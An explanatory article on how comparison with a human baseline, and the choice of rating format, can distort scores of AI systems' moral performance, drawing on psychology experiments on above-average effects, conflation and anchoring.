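# How comparison with a human baseline distorts evaluations of AI moral performance

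## What it means to score an AI's morals against a human

Researchers test AI systems on moral performance as well as on skills such as coding or mathematics. Moral performance means giving morally acceptable answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes it from moral competence, the capacity to give such answers for the right reasons. Most of the systems tested are language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. In most tests, the model reads a moral problem and writes a verdict or some advice.

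A score on a moral test means little by itself. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a benchmark on which the best models earned roughly 60–70% against criteria written by philosophers. He points out that it was hard to know what 60% meant without a human score for comparison. This is the reason to use a human baseline, which is the human answers, scores or imagined "typical human" against which a researcher compares an AI system. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call such baselines vital for interpreting AI evaluations, but complain that researchers collect and document them too loosely to support the claims of "super-human" performance that often follow.

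In an invented case, a friend has noticed that a colleague claims about £15 a week in taxi fares for journeys he makes on foot, and asks whether to report him. A language model advises the friend to speak to the colleague privately, ask him to stop and pay the money back, report him if he carries on, and not sign any of his claims in the meantime. A person recruited online advises the friend to leave it, because it's small change and the friend doesn't know what is going on in the colleague's home, but not to lie if the boss asks directly.

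### Agreement, relative standing and adequacy

A researcher could use a human baseline to measure any of three things. One is agreement, or how often the model's verdicts on a set of cases match people's. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) uses the majority verdict of three people per case, and treats it as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". That caution makes sense. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) offers an analogy from arithmetic, in which a system that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. We wouldn't call that system good at maths. Matching verdicts may also rest on different reasons. Two people can both tell the friend to keep quiet, one because £15 is trivial and the other because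 the friend has no proof.

Relative standing, by contrast, is whether judges consider the model's answer better than a person's, and it depends heavily on which person. Kilov and colleagues call outdoing the general population "a relatively low bar", and an answer that is judged better than one from a member of the public might well be judged worse than one from a professional ethicist.

An answer can also be scored for adequacy, meaning whether it is good enough by a written moral standard. Similarly, *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI systems that build financial spreadsheets, bases its pass mark on what the work requires, regardless of what share of human modelers would reach it. A moral standard might require that the advice not help to hide the fraud and that it mention any risk to the friend. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) propose a general standard of this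 kind, which they call reasonableness. It requires verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons for them, consistency across similar cases, and that any mistakes be reasonable ones.

Any such standard reflects someone's values. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that it is impossible to benchmark whether a system "is ethical", and that researchers should talk about values instead because they would then have to say whose values they mean. Researchers can follow the practical advice to state the standard and its source even if they doubt the impossibility claim. A human baseline helps with judging adequacy only indirectly, by showing how hard the standard is to meet (which Lazar was missing). A model's failure to meet the standard does not become acceptable because most people also fail.

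Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compare the model's judgments with some reference standard. In another 7, blinded judges try to tell human answers from machine answers or pick the more ethical one. The remaining 10 check whether the model's verdicts are reasonable.

A system can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose seven people in ten say the friend should not report the colleague. A model that replies "Don't report him, and if anyone asks, say you saw nothing" agrees with the majority but fails any standard that rules out lying. The model in the invented case advises a report if the fraud goes on, so it might be in the minority on a strict yes-or-no count. Judges could still prefer its answer to the recruited person's, even if they would have kept quiet themselves. If the recruited person had typed only "lol no", judges could prefer the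 model's answer even if nobody should follow its advice.

### One answer through five formats

The researcher also has to choose a format, meaning the judge's task and how the result becomes a number. Five formats are common, and the expenses case can be used in all of them.

In a direct comparison, a single question covers both the model and the human. The rater reads the model's advice and marks how moral it is compared with a typical human's, from 1 ("much less moral") through 3 ("about the same") to 5 ("much more moral"). The model's advice, which is being rated, is the target, and the typical human's advice, which it is compared with, is the referent. Psychologists developed these terms for people rating people and objects. For instance, in *Reversed better-than-average effect in direct comparisons of nonsocial stimuli*, Niewiarowski, Karyłowski and colleagues (2013) had students rate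 one cupcake against a group of others.

Suppose the average rating is 4.1. That number describes only how the AI compares with a human, so it could come from two excellent answers or two poor ones. The researcher also has no record of the typical human each rater had in mind, who may have been unusually virtuous or just someone the rater knew. Some raters may not have compared anything. A rater who thinks "good advice" and marks 4 has judged how good the AI's answer is in itself, when the question was how it compares with a human's. This mistake, known as conflation, is one possible cause of the above-average effect, the tendency to rate almost any member of a good group as better than the group's average and almost any member of a bad group as worse.

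The alternative is to ask for two ratings and subtract. *Unrealistic Optimism* (Joshi and Carter, 2013), a paper on how people judge their own chances in life, calls this the indirect method and the single question the direct method. In an indirect comparison, the rater scores the moral quality of the model's advice and the recruited person's advice separately, each from 1 to 7. Each score is an absolute rating, meaning that the question doesn't name anything to compare the advice with. If the averages are 5.6 and 5.4, the researcher reports a gap of 0.2 and also knows that both scores were fairly high, which the direct method doesn't show.

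No rater directly compares the two answers. Subtracting one score from the other also assumes that a 5 means the same thing in both ratings. It may not, if raters expect less of a machine and call its advice "good" more readily. This is a case of shifting standards, as when "tall" means one height for women and another for men. Removing the point of comparison from the question also doesn't stop raters from using one. Haak and Schaer (2025), who study slanted wording in news texts, observe in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* that anyone giving an absolute score has to compare the text with a "hypothetical baseline" at each level of the scale.

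The order of the ratings can also matter. Anchoring is the influence of a previously considered value or example on a later judgment. A rater who has just read the recruited person's "leave it" may find the model's advice more scrupulous than if they had read the advice alone. That would be contrast, in which a judgment moves away from the comparison standard. Movement towards the standard is called assimilation.

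A side-by-side choice puts both answers on the screen and has the rater pick the better one. The referent is now an actual piece of text, which cures the vagueness of the "typical human", though it makes the result depend on which human answer the researcher picked. The Comparative Moral Turing Test usually takes this form or something close to it: an AI passes if judges find its moral answers at least as good as a human's. Researchers also have to decide on a source label, that is, what to tell raters about whether an answer came from a person or an AI. (A direct comparison with "a typical human" half gives the game away in the question.)

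Suppose 70 of 100 raters pick the model's advice. To turn many such choices into a scale, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source a strength and derives the chance of winning from the difference between strengths:

P(AI wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − h))

Here a is the AI's strength and h is the human's. With h fixed at zero, a 70% win rate makes a equal to ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Adding ten to both strengths leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so the scale doesn't measure whether either answer is good. It also omits the size of each preference and the reason for it, because a rater who found the model's advice slightly better, one who found it far better, and one who liked the tidier layout each count as one vote.

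Human raters are slow and cost money, so many researchers instead use a judge model, a language model that grades responses or chooses between them. In pairwise judging, it receives both answers and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. In pointwise judging, it scores each answer alone, say from 1 to 10. In the expenses case, the judge model might pick the AI's advice in a pairwise comparison but give both answers an 8 when scoring them separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes how pointwise scores make subtle differences hard to see, while pairwise comparisons can amplify subtle differences that don't matter, such as tone.

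Either way, no person has judged anything, and the only human contribution is the text of the human answer. The judge model's output also depends on its instructions. *Dear Algo* (2026), which deals with search results and not morals, treats the model version, prompt, scoring guide and scale as parts of one measuring instrument, so a check on one combination does not necessarily apply to another.

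The last format is a benchmark score printed beside a human score. LaCroix and Luccioni define a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric. The expenses case becomes one item among hundreds, with a yes-or-no question (should the friend report the colleague?) and a correct answer. In many benchmarks, the correct answer is the one most annotators chose, which here is "no". The model advised talking first and reporting later if necessary, but someone has to classify this as "yes" or "no". If it is classified as "yes", the model loses the point, and the score does not reflect anything it wrote about repayment and signatures.

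When the answer key is the majority verdict, a person's score measures how often they agree with the majority. If 70% of people give the majority verdict on every item, the average person scores 70%, and a model that always gives that verdict scores 100%. The model scores 30 points above the human baseline only because it agrees with the majority more often than the average person does.

With other kinds of answer key, the human score still depends on who took the test and how. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI. That rule is sensible for general abilities, but schooling is less obviously the right requirement for a moral baseline. *MBABench-2.0* omits a human score because it would vary with the experience of the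 people tested, the time they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work.

### When a difference counts as distortion

So the same advice has scored 4.1 out of 5, led by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, won 70% of votes, both won and tied when a model was the judge, and failed a benchmark item. The format does not explain all of these differences.

Distortion is a change in the result when the format changes and the responses do not. Random error is the variation from one sample of raters to another. If the researcher repeats the side-by-side choice with another 100 raters, the model might win 66 votes or 74, because the standard error at that sample size is about 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 raters, the standard error falls to about half a point. Adding raters makes the estimate of the distorted result more precise but does not reduce the distortion.

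Two formats can also give different results without distortion if they measure different things. The failed benchmark item measures whether the AI agrees with the majority, while the 70% win rate measures how it compares with the human baseline, so both results can be correct. The tie in the judge model's scores may also be compatible with the win in its forced choice, since a whole-number scale can hide a small difference.

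It is harder to tell whether the 4.1 and the 0.2 contradict each other. Both concern relative standing, and one looks like a clear lead while the other looks like almost none. But the scales have different units that can't be converted into each other, and the human baseline has changed from an imagined typical person to one recruited person. To blame the format, a researcher would have to keep the baseline the same and still find a contradiction.

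Swapping the target and the referent can produce a contradiction. Suppose a fresh group of raters marks how moral a typical human's advice is compared with the model's, on the same five-point scale. If the model's advice really is 1.1 points above the midpoint, the typical human's should be 1.1 below it, at 1.9. If the raters give it 3.4 instead, each is rated more moral than the other. Both can't be true, and the contradiction can't be explained by saying that the two groups answered different questions.

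In this simple case the researcher can estimate the size of the distortion. If d is the model's real advantage and p is the boost that either side gets from being the target, then d + p = 1.1 and p − d = 0.4, so p is 0.75 and d is 0.35. About two thirds of the apparent lead came from the way the question was asked. This estimate assumes that the boost is equally strong in both directions and that the two groups pictured the same typical human.

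## Experiments on comparing one thing with an average

The swapped ratings in the expenses case were invented, but psychologists have found the same kind of contradiction in real ratings of soaps, sofas and quiz scores. None of their experiments involved AI. In most, people compared things they had no personal stake in, so vanity can't explain the errors.

Much of the research asked people to compare themselves with others, so vanity was the natural explanation for the results. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled many such studies and found that people reliably rate themselves above their average peer, more so on personality traits than on abilities. According to *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments* (Chambers and Windschitl, 2004), most explanations of this effect assume a motive such as protecting self-esteem.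 If such motives fully explained the effect, researchers evaluating AI could ignore it, since few people's self-esteem depends on a chatbot's advice.

But people also rate themselves below average at some things. In a 1999 study by the psychologist Justin Kruger, people tended to rate themselves above their peers at easy skills, such as using a computer mouse, and below them at hard ones, such as sculpting figures from clay. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated the study with a plan registered in advance and found the same pattern. Vanity would presumably lead people to claim they were good at sculpture too, so the pattern makes more sense if people mostly report their own ability and forget that everyone else also finds the mouse easy and the clay hard.

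### One soap against five

In *No One in My Group Can Be Below the Group's Average* (1997), Yechiel Klar and Eilath Giladi asked participants to compare a randomly chosen peer, rather than themselves, with the rest of the group. Participants tended to rate the peer above average, even when they knew nothing about the person except an identification number.

*When standards are wide of the mark* (Giladi and Klar, 2002) reports experiments in which participants compared objects instead of people. In one, participants smelled either six pleasant soaps or six unpleasant ones. Each participant then drew a slip of paper to select one of the six, smelled that soap again, and rated it against the average of the other five. Participants tended to rate the selected soap as better than the rest if the set was pleasant, and as worse if the set was unpleasant. These tendencies are called the above-average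 effect and the below-average effect. Another experiment found the same pattern when people wrote down six healthy foods or six unhealthy ones and compared the food on a randomly selected line with the others on the list.

Any single participant could have been right, because some soaps in a set are nicer than others, so the error shows only in the average rating. Suppose three soaps deserve scores of 6, 7 and 8. The worst is 1.5 points below the average of the other two, the middle one is level with it, and the best is 1.5 points above it. These differences add up to zero, as they would for any scores. If the target is picked at random, accurate ratings should therefore average out at "the same as the rest". In the same way, a group of attractive job candidates can't all be better than the group's mean. *Everybody Will Win, and All Must Be Hired* (2015) compares this kind of mistake with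 a better-known one in probability, where people give several mutually exclusive events chances that add up to more than 100%.

The above-average effect usually disappears in indirect comparisons, and this is the most useful clue about its cause. Windschitl, Conybeare and Krizan, in *Direct-Comparison Judgments* (2008), reviewed the earlier experiments and found that most showed no such effect in indirect comparisons, while a few showed the opposite. So people who say that a soap is better than the others in its set may well score it no higher than the others when they rate each one separately.

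### Why the target gets extra credit

People may simply think more about the target than about the things it is compared with, which psychologists call focalism. A question about how one soap compares with the others makes that soap the topic. Windschitl and colleagues give the example of a person who likes Seattle, Boston and Miami equally. When asked how Seattle compares with the other two, this person thinks of many attractive things about Seattle and only a few about Boston or Miami, and concludes that Seattle is more attractive. On this view, "How tall is A compared with B?" and "How tall is B compared with A?" are psychologically different questions.

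The trouble could also lie in the vagueness of a group. A single soap is easy to assess, whereas "the other soaps" is a blur. People may give more weight to the judgment they find easier or feel surer of, and they would do this even if the wording treated both sides alike. (The word "average" adds a problem of its own, because many people take it to mean something below the middle, as Kim, Kwon and Chiu (2017) argue.)

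Giladi and Klar proposed that people use a mixture of two standards. The correct standard for a pleasant soap is local: the other five soaps on the table. But people also compare it with all the other soaps they remember, and because many of those are worse, the pleasant soap is easily better than the mixed standard. When the soaps on the table are unpleasant, most remembered soaps are nicer, so an unpleasant soap is judged worse than the mixed standard.

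*When good = better than average* (Moore, 2007) proposed a more mundane cause, conflation. Unlike the other explanations, which all concern how people form a comparison, conflation concerns how they report it. A scale from "much worse than average" to "much better than average" doesn't specify how large a difference counts as "much better". People have to decide that for themselves, and what they know about how good the target is influences their decision. They may therefore mark the wrong number even when the comparison they have in mind is accurate.

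A later paper, *Why the Parts Are Better (or Worse) Than the Whole*, added another possible explanation, that people compare the target with the rest on whatever makes the target distinctive. For example, they compare a resort known for its coral reef with other resorts on their reefs, where it is bound to rate higher. In experiments on holiday destinations, the target's unique attribute came to mind more easily than its other attributes. People also rated a popular destination as less above average when one of those other attributes was the salient standard of comparison.

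Ignorance of how the items compare does not explain the effect well. *Searching for the Limits and Explanations of the Nonselective Superiority Bias* (2013) reports an experiment in which participants ranked all the items before comparing one with the rest, and the effect did not shrink.

### Moore's quizzes

Moore tested conflation by asking for the same comparison in several ways. If people form a lopsided comparison, the error should appear however they report it. If the error comes from the vague scale, a more exact question should reduce it.

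In his first experiment, 139 students at Carnegie Mellon University took either an easy or a hard version of a ten-question trivia quiz. They averaged 8.9 correct answers on the easy version ("How many inches are there in a foot?") and 2.0 on the hard one ("How many verses are there in the Greek national anthem?"). Each student was compared only with people who had taken the same version, so the difficulty of the quiz was no reason to expect a high or low rank.

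Moore then used four measures of how the students thought they compared with others. They bet up to $3 on beating a randomly drawn opponent. They estimated their own score and the opponent's, which gave him an indirect comparison. They rated themselves against everyone who took the same quiz, on a scale from 1 ("well below average") to 7 ("well above average"). They also estimated the percentage of the group that had scored lower than they had.

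| Measure | Easy quiz | Hard quiz | Variance explained by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point rating (4 = average) | 4.96 | 3.30 | 29% |
| Own estimated score minus opponent's | +0.59 | −0.77 | 17% |
| Estimated percentage with lower scores | 58.8 | 39.7 | 14% |
| Bet on winning | $1.64 | $1.01 | 10% |

The last column gives the share of the variation in students' answers that depended on which quiz they took. It was 29% on the vague seven-point scale and 14% on the percentile question, a statistically significant difference. Both are direct comparisons, and the percentile question did slightly better than the indirect comparison, so directness alone isn't the problem. The numbers on the seven-point scale lacked a clear meaning.

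Although the seven-point question was about relative performance, the ratings correlated more strongly with students' actual scores (0.66) than with their actual percentile ranks (0.46). Of the four measures, this was the only one that followed absolute performance significantly more closely than relative performance.

Conflation can't be the only cause, however, because half the effect remained on the percentile question. Moore argues only that it is one cause among several. He also gave some students better information, such as the scores of ten other people, but this did not significantly reduce the effect of difficulty. These students were still judging themselves, so some of the remaining effect could have come from pride, or from disappointment at doing badly.

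His later experiments removed these possibilities one at a time. In the second, 64 people saw the scores of ten quiz-takers and judged each against the whole group, so they had nothing to guess and no reason to flatter anyone. On the seven-point scale, they gave the easy-quiz takers an average of 4.50 and the hard-quiz takers 3.74. On the percentile question, the averages were 42.5 and 39.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

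Most members of a group can be above its mean. If four people score 9 and one scores 4, the mean is 8 and four of the five are above it. Those four are each one point above the mean and the fifth is four points below, so the distances cancel. Moore points out that people who use the scale evenly should therefore average 4 on both quizzes, even if most of the ratings are above 4.

The third experiment replaced the group with one other person. Each of the 66 participants saw two people's scores, either 8 and 9 from the easy quiz or 1 and 2 from the hard one, and rated each person relative to the other from 1 ("much worse") to 7 ("much better"). If one person is slightly better, the other must be slightly worse, so the two ratings should average 4. They averaged 4.14 for the easy quiz and 3.91 for the hard one. The difference between the quizzes was statistically significant, though the easy-quiz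 average on its own was only marginally above 4. Since participants compared two individuals, the vagueness of a group can't explain this difference.

In the fourth experiment, 114 people compared the same pairs of scores on two versions of the seven-point scale. One ran from "much worse" through "same" to "much better", and the other from "3 points worse" through "same score" to "3 points better". Moore also varied the order of the questions, which he had not done before. With verbal labels, the average was 4.27 for the easy quiz and 3.96 for the hard one, so participants tended to rate each of two good scores as better than the other. With numerical labels, the averages were 4.03 and 3.97, and the difference was no longer significant.

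These experiments show that the error doesn't require pride, missing information or a vague group. Moore thinks unequal attention is also an unlikely cause, because participants had little reason to concentrate on one of two strangers. That argument is less convincing, since the question was how Person A did compared with Person B, and on the focalism account this wording is enough to draw attention to A. The numerical scale is better evidence for his view, because the effect nearly vanished even though the wording was the same. But comparing 9 with 8 on a scale marked in points takes only subtraction, so participants didn't need to form an impression that attention could bias. The experiments establish that vague labels let absolute quality influence a comparison, but they don't rule out a role for attention.

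Conflation also worked in the other direction. When participants rated each score separately from 0 to 10, numerical labels produced averages of 8.46 for the easy quiz and 1.51 for the hard one, almost exactly the true figures of 8.5 and 1.5. Verbal labels, which ran from "very badly" to "very well", produced 7.94 and 2.71. Participants using verbal labels apparently judged a low score less harshly when everyone did badly on the quiz, so an absolute rating on a verbal scale is partly a relative one. Moore argues that indirect comparisons avoid this problem because ratings of the target and the referent shift by similar amounts, which cancel when the researcher subtracts one from the other.

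*Inflated Applicants* (2013) reports that professionals judging other people's performances remained strongly biased even when they had complete information about them. The bias persisted even in decisions such as admissions, where the format kept them from rating everyone above everyone else. The performances differed in how easy they were to achieve, and people can fail to allow for ease even if they understand the scale.

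### When the effect reverses

Windschitl and colleagues discovered by accident that the above-average effect can reverse. In their first experiment, planned largely as a pilot, 40 students saw photographs of sofas, hotel rooms and holiday destinations in sets of five. Each set was either attractive or merely fair. One photograph appeared in one box on the screen and the other four in a second box. The students compared the two boxes on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favoured the single item. Attractive sets averaged −0.54, which means that students tended to rate one attractive item as worse than four others like it. Fair sets averaged about zero.

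The researchers first suspected the wording, which had treated both boxes alike to avoid focalism. In the next experiment, they asked half of the students a question that made the single item the target, such as "how does the sofa in A compare with the sofas in B?" Those students' average was still negative (−0.52). In a third experiment, the researchers put all five photographs in one row and marked the target with an X, which made it look more like a member of the group. The average was −0.35. So neither naming the target in the question nor using a group as the referent was enough to restore the usual effect.

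The remaining difference was that people in the soap experiment had smelled all six soaps before they learned which one to judge, whereas these students knew the target from the start. In the fourth experiment, 87 students looked at all five photographs for at least 12 seconds before the X appeared. The usual effects returned, at +0.22 for attractive sets and −0.27 for fair ones. Yet when the same students rated the attractive items and groups separately, they rated the single items 0.69 points lower than the groups, so indirect comparison favoured the group even though direct comparison had favoured the single item.

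Two more experiments tested why timing matters. In one, each photograph stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the computer could record what students looked at. They viewed the target last 62.7% of the time if they learned late which photograph it was, and 43.3% if they knew from the start. In the other, the researchers controlled the order. Students who saw an attractive target last rated it +0.38 relative to the other four photographs, while those who saw the other four last rated it −0.04. People seem to give more weight to whatever they have just looked at.

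The final experiment, with 206 students, came closest to moral evaluation. Some of the new photographs showed people with spotless reputations, such as Nelson Mandela and Mother Teresa, and others showed people with tarnished ones, such as Richard Nixon and Kenneth Lay, the former head of the energy company Enron. The students judged how moral one person was compared with the others in the set. Across all 16 sets of photographs, targets from superior sets averaged +0.03 when the X was there from the start. When it appeared late, they averaged +0.18 or +0.24, depending on whether the other photographs stayed on the screen. The researchers give no separate result for morality, but the new sets as a whole showed a similar pattern to the sofas and hotel rooms.

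Even that +0.03 probably reflects some extra weight on the target. In separate ratings, the same students scored the groups 0.46 points higher than the single items, so a comparison that weighted both equally should have come out negative.

It isn't clear why people rate a group of attractive things above a single one. They may judge the group by its best member, or the number of attractive items may influence them. In experiments with buttons, buildings and cupcakes, Niewiarowski and colleagues found that the preference for the group grew with its size. Their results also suggest that timing is not the whole explanation. In the button experiment, students saw the full display before learning which button to judge, and they still preferred the group, perhaps because coloured outlines marked the target and the group at the same moment, so neither was identified last. An indirect comparison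 may therefore not be neutral if one side is a single item and the other is a group.

### The arithmetic of unequal weights

A simple equation describes how a target can gain from being the target:

C = aT − bR

C is the answer to a direct comparison, with zero meaning "the same". T and R are the merits of the target and the referent, measured from a neutral point, so that good things are positive and bad things negative. The weights a and b are how much T and R count, and in a fair comparison they are equal.

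Researchers estimate the weights with path analysis, which measures how strongly people's separate ratings of the target and the referent predict their direct comparison of the two. In an earlier trivia quiz study that Moore uses as an example, the target's weight was about 0.45 and the referent's about 0.29. The numbers below are only illustrative, because they combine those weights with merits chosen for easy arithmetic.

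If the target and the referent are equally good, with T = R = +2, the answer is 0.45 × 2 − 0.29 × 2 = +0.32, so the target appears better. If they are equally bad, with T = R = −2, the answer is −0.32 and the target appears worse. The target can appear better even when it is worse than the referent, as with T = 1.5 and R = 2, where the answer is about +0.10.

Swapping the roles exposes the problem, because the two answers should sum to zero. With both merits at +2, each side scores +0.32 when it is the target, and the sum is 0.64. In general, the sum of the two answers is

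(a − b)(T + R)

This sum is zero for any pair of items if the weights are equal. Otherwise, it grows with how good or bad the two items are overall, regardless of the gap between them. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives (a + b)(T − R), which depends only on the gap. That is why the swap in the expenses case could separate the model's real advantage from the boost for being the target. In Moore's fourth experiment, where participants rated both people in each pair, an average of 4.27 on the verbal scale means the two ratings together were 0.54 points too high.

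The equation doesn't reveal why the weights are unequal. Extra attention to the target would raise a or lower b. Conflation has the same result. Suppose a person's answer is partly the true difference, T − R, and partly the target's own merit, T, with a share k for the latter:

(1 − k)(T − R) + kT = T − (1 − k)R

The referent again counts for less than the target. The same happens if people compare the target with a blend of the referent and the general standard. If the referent's share of the blend is w, and zero on the merit scale stands for the general standard, they are in effect calculating T − wR. With suitable values of k and w, all of these explanations fit the same ratings equally well, so Moore had to change the response scale, and Windschitl and colleagues had to change the timing, to learn anything about causes.

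Estimated weights can also mislead. Moore and Small (2007) describe the usual finding from studies of happiness, that people's claims to be happier than others depend strongly on how happy they feel and only weakly on how happy they think others are. Researchers have taken this as evidence that people give too little weight to others. Moore warns that the estimated weights can be unequal even when people's weighting is unbiased. Suppose three people score 4, 6 and 8 on a quiz, all know that the average is 6, and correctly report that they are 2 below, level and 2 above. Each has taken full account of the average, but because all three gave the same figure for it, it can't explain any of the differences between their answers. A path analysis would attribute those differences entirely to their own scores. In practice, estimates of an average will vary less from person to person than estimates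 of individual scores, and this alone can make the average's weight look small.

The 0.45 and 0.29 are therefore weak evidence of bias by themselves. In the example of the three honest quiz-takers, the comparisons average zero and would still sum to zero if someone swapped the roles. Ratings that fail those checks are much harder to explain without bias.

### A prediction for AI answers

The following prediction about the question "How moral is this AI answer compared with a typical human's?" is extrapolated from experiments with soaps, sofas and quizzes, and is not a finding about AI.

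If raters give the AI's answer more weight than the imagined human's, the result should depend on how good the answers are in general. On easy moral questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet, nearly everyone answers well, so an AI that does exactly as well as people should appear more moral than they are. On questions that AI and humans both tend to answer poorly, the same AI should appear less moral. A researcher could therefore change the apparent winner by choosing different questions, even if the AI and the humans were equal on every one. As models' answers improve, the boost from this extra weight should grow, whether or not the models have moved further ahead of people.

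The usual order should make this worse, because the rater reads the AI's answer immediately before the question, usually without having seen any human answer. This resembles the condition in which students saw the target last and rated it +0.38, although those students had seen the referents earlier. If the rater reads an actual human answer last, the AI's advantage should shrink. It may not disappear, since Moore's participants still made the error with two known scores in front of them.

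The size of the effect is harder to predict. When people in the experiments compared other people or objects, the average rating was typically a few tenths of a point from where it should have been on a seven-point scale. An error of that size could turn a tie into a statistically significant lead in a large survey, but it would not explain an average rating of 6. Moral answers may produce larger errors than quiz scores because morality has no agreed unit with which to label the scale. Raters may also judge machines by different standards, which the equation does not account for.

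Asking the question twice, once with the AI as the target and once with the "typical human" as the target, would test the prediction. If the AI is ahead only because it is the target, the "typical human" should get a similar boost as the target, and the two ratings should sum to more than zero when the answers being judged are good and less than zero when they are bad.

The AI's answer is a specific text, while the typical human is a vague idea, and the extra weight may go to whichever side is more specific. Suppose the AI's answer has a weight of 0.45 and the human's 0.29, regardless of which is the target. If both have a merit of +2, the AI scores +0.32 when it is the target, and the human scores −0.32 when the roles are swapped. These scores sum to zero, as they should in a fair comparison, even though the AI is rated above an equally good human. To detect that error, the researcher would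 have to replace the typical human with a specific human answer.

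## Experiments on anchors and on what "a typical human" brings to mind

A specific human answer gives raters something definite to compare with, but it can also change how they see the AI's answer. The vague labels in Moore's quizzes affected how people reported their judgments, whereas a comparison standard can change the judgment itself before a rater marks the scale. The experiments on this asked people to judge quantities, crimes, faces, and themselves or other people, so applying their results to AI answers is an extrapolation.

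### The wheel of fortune

The classic demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10, and 45 in the group that started from 65. An arbitrary difference of 55 points in the starting numbers therefore produced a difference of 20 points in the estimates, or about 36% as much. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

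A percentage has a fixed meaning, so vague labels can't explain this result. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number they have and adjust it too little. They also gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median was 2,250 when the sum began 8 × 7 × 6 and 512 when it began 1 × 2 × 3, presumably because students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. (The correct answer is 40,320.)

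Adjustment is a natural explanation for the multiplication, but less so for the wheel, since few people would take its number as a serious first guess. The psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed that considering a standard makes evidence consistent with it easier to recall. To decide whether the true figure is above or below 65%, people consider whether it could be about 65% and recall facts that suggest it is, such as how many countries Africa has. They still have those facts in mind when they make their own estimate. In one of their experiments, people first considered whether the average German car cost more or less than a given price. After considering a high price, they were quicker to recognise the names of expensive makes, and after a low price, the names of cheaper ones.

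If moral comparisons work in the same way, the standard a rater has in mind affects which parts of an answer they notice. In the expenses case, a rater who thinks of a conscientious person may notice that the answer calls for the money to be paid back, while a rater who thinks of someone who avoids trouble may notice that it puts off the report.

Anchoring on factual questions has replicated very well. In the Many Labs project, published in 2014, psychologists asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples four anchoring questions and found larger effects than the original study had. The evidence on preferences is weaker. The economists Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated a well-known experiment in which an arbitrary number influenced how much money people wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect. Moral ratings are neither factual estimates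 nor prices, so neither result shows how large the effect on them would be.

### Towards the standard or away from it

Anchoring on a number is a form of assimilation, but judgments of crimes often show contrast. In *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence* (Rodríguez and Blanco, 2016), 152 students chose prison sentences for five crimes. For half of the students, the first four were severe crimes, such as negligent homicide. For the rest, they were milder ones, such as threatening behaviour. The fifth was the same violent robbery for everyone, with a legal range of 12 to 36 months. Students who had judged severe crimes first were more likely to choose 12 or 16 months for the robbery, and less likely to choose 32 or 36.

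Contrast and anchoring predicted opposite results in this design, because the severe crimes also carried longer sentences. Anchoring on those sentences would have led students to give the robber more time, but they gave him less. *It's all relative* reports a similar result for people who imagined sitting on a grand jury. They judged the evidence in a case stronger, and were more likely to send the case to trial, when the cases around it were weak.

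Rodríguez and Blanco suggest that people tend to anchor when they make one judgment from several pieces of information, and to contrast when they judge each piece separately. If so, a rater who scores a human answer and then the AI's would exaggerate the difference between them. A rater who reads ten of a model's answers and gives the model a single mark would lean towards their impression of the first answer.

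The distance between the standard and the target also matters. *A New Standard for Comparison Research* (Barker, 2020) describes the usual theory, in which moderate standards pull judgments towards them and extreme ones push judgments away. In experiments by Barker and the psychologist Roland Imhoff, people rated a neutral face shown beside a second face. Ratings of the neutral face's extraversion moved towards a second face that was only slightly different, but this pull weakened and then reversed as the second face became more extreme. For trustworthiness, the trait closest to morality, even extreme faces did not clearly push ratings away. Barker also found that the effect varied with the question, so a result for "honest" might not hold for "fair".

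Contrast seems to be more common than assimilation when people compare themselves with others. *Comparisons Inform Me Who I Am* (Morina, 2021) summarises a review of 145 publications that found a general contrast effect, which was weaker when people had similarity in mind beforehand. Mussweiler's theory explains this by people's quick first impression of whether the target and the standard are alike. If they seem alike, people look for further similarities and assimilate, and if they seem different, people look for differences and contrast. A source label could therefore affect even a rater with no opinion about machines, because labelling one of two pieces of advice "written by an AI" puts it in a different category and may prompt the rater to look for differences.

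Moral condemnation complicates this picture. In *Reluctance to Downplay*, Geiser, Silver and Small (2025) asked 1,168 American adults to judge two real cases of sexual misconduct in random order. More than 80 women had accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein of violent assault, and five had accused the comedian Louis CK of milder misconduct. Participants chose a punishment for each man from 0 (none) to 10 (the death penalty).

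| Case | Punishment when judged first | Punishment when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Weinstein (more severe) | 7.57 | 7.85 |
| Louis CK (less severe) | 4.92 | 5.49 |

Weinstein's punishment rose when people had first judged Louis CK's milder case, as contrast predicts. Louis CK's punishment rose by twice as much when people had first judged Weinstein, although contrast predicts that it should have fallen. Geiser and colleagues think that people avoid calling one bad act less bad than another because doing so may look like excusing it. In the group that judged Weinstein first, 16.8% gave both men the same punishment, compared with 5.8% in the group that judged Louis CK first.

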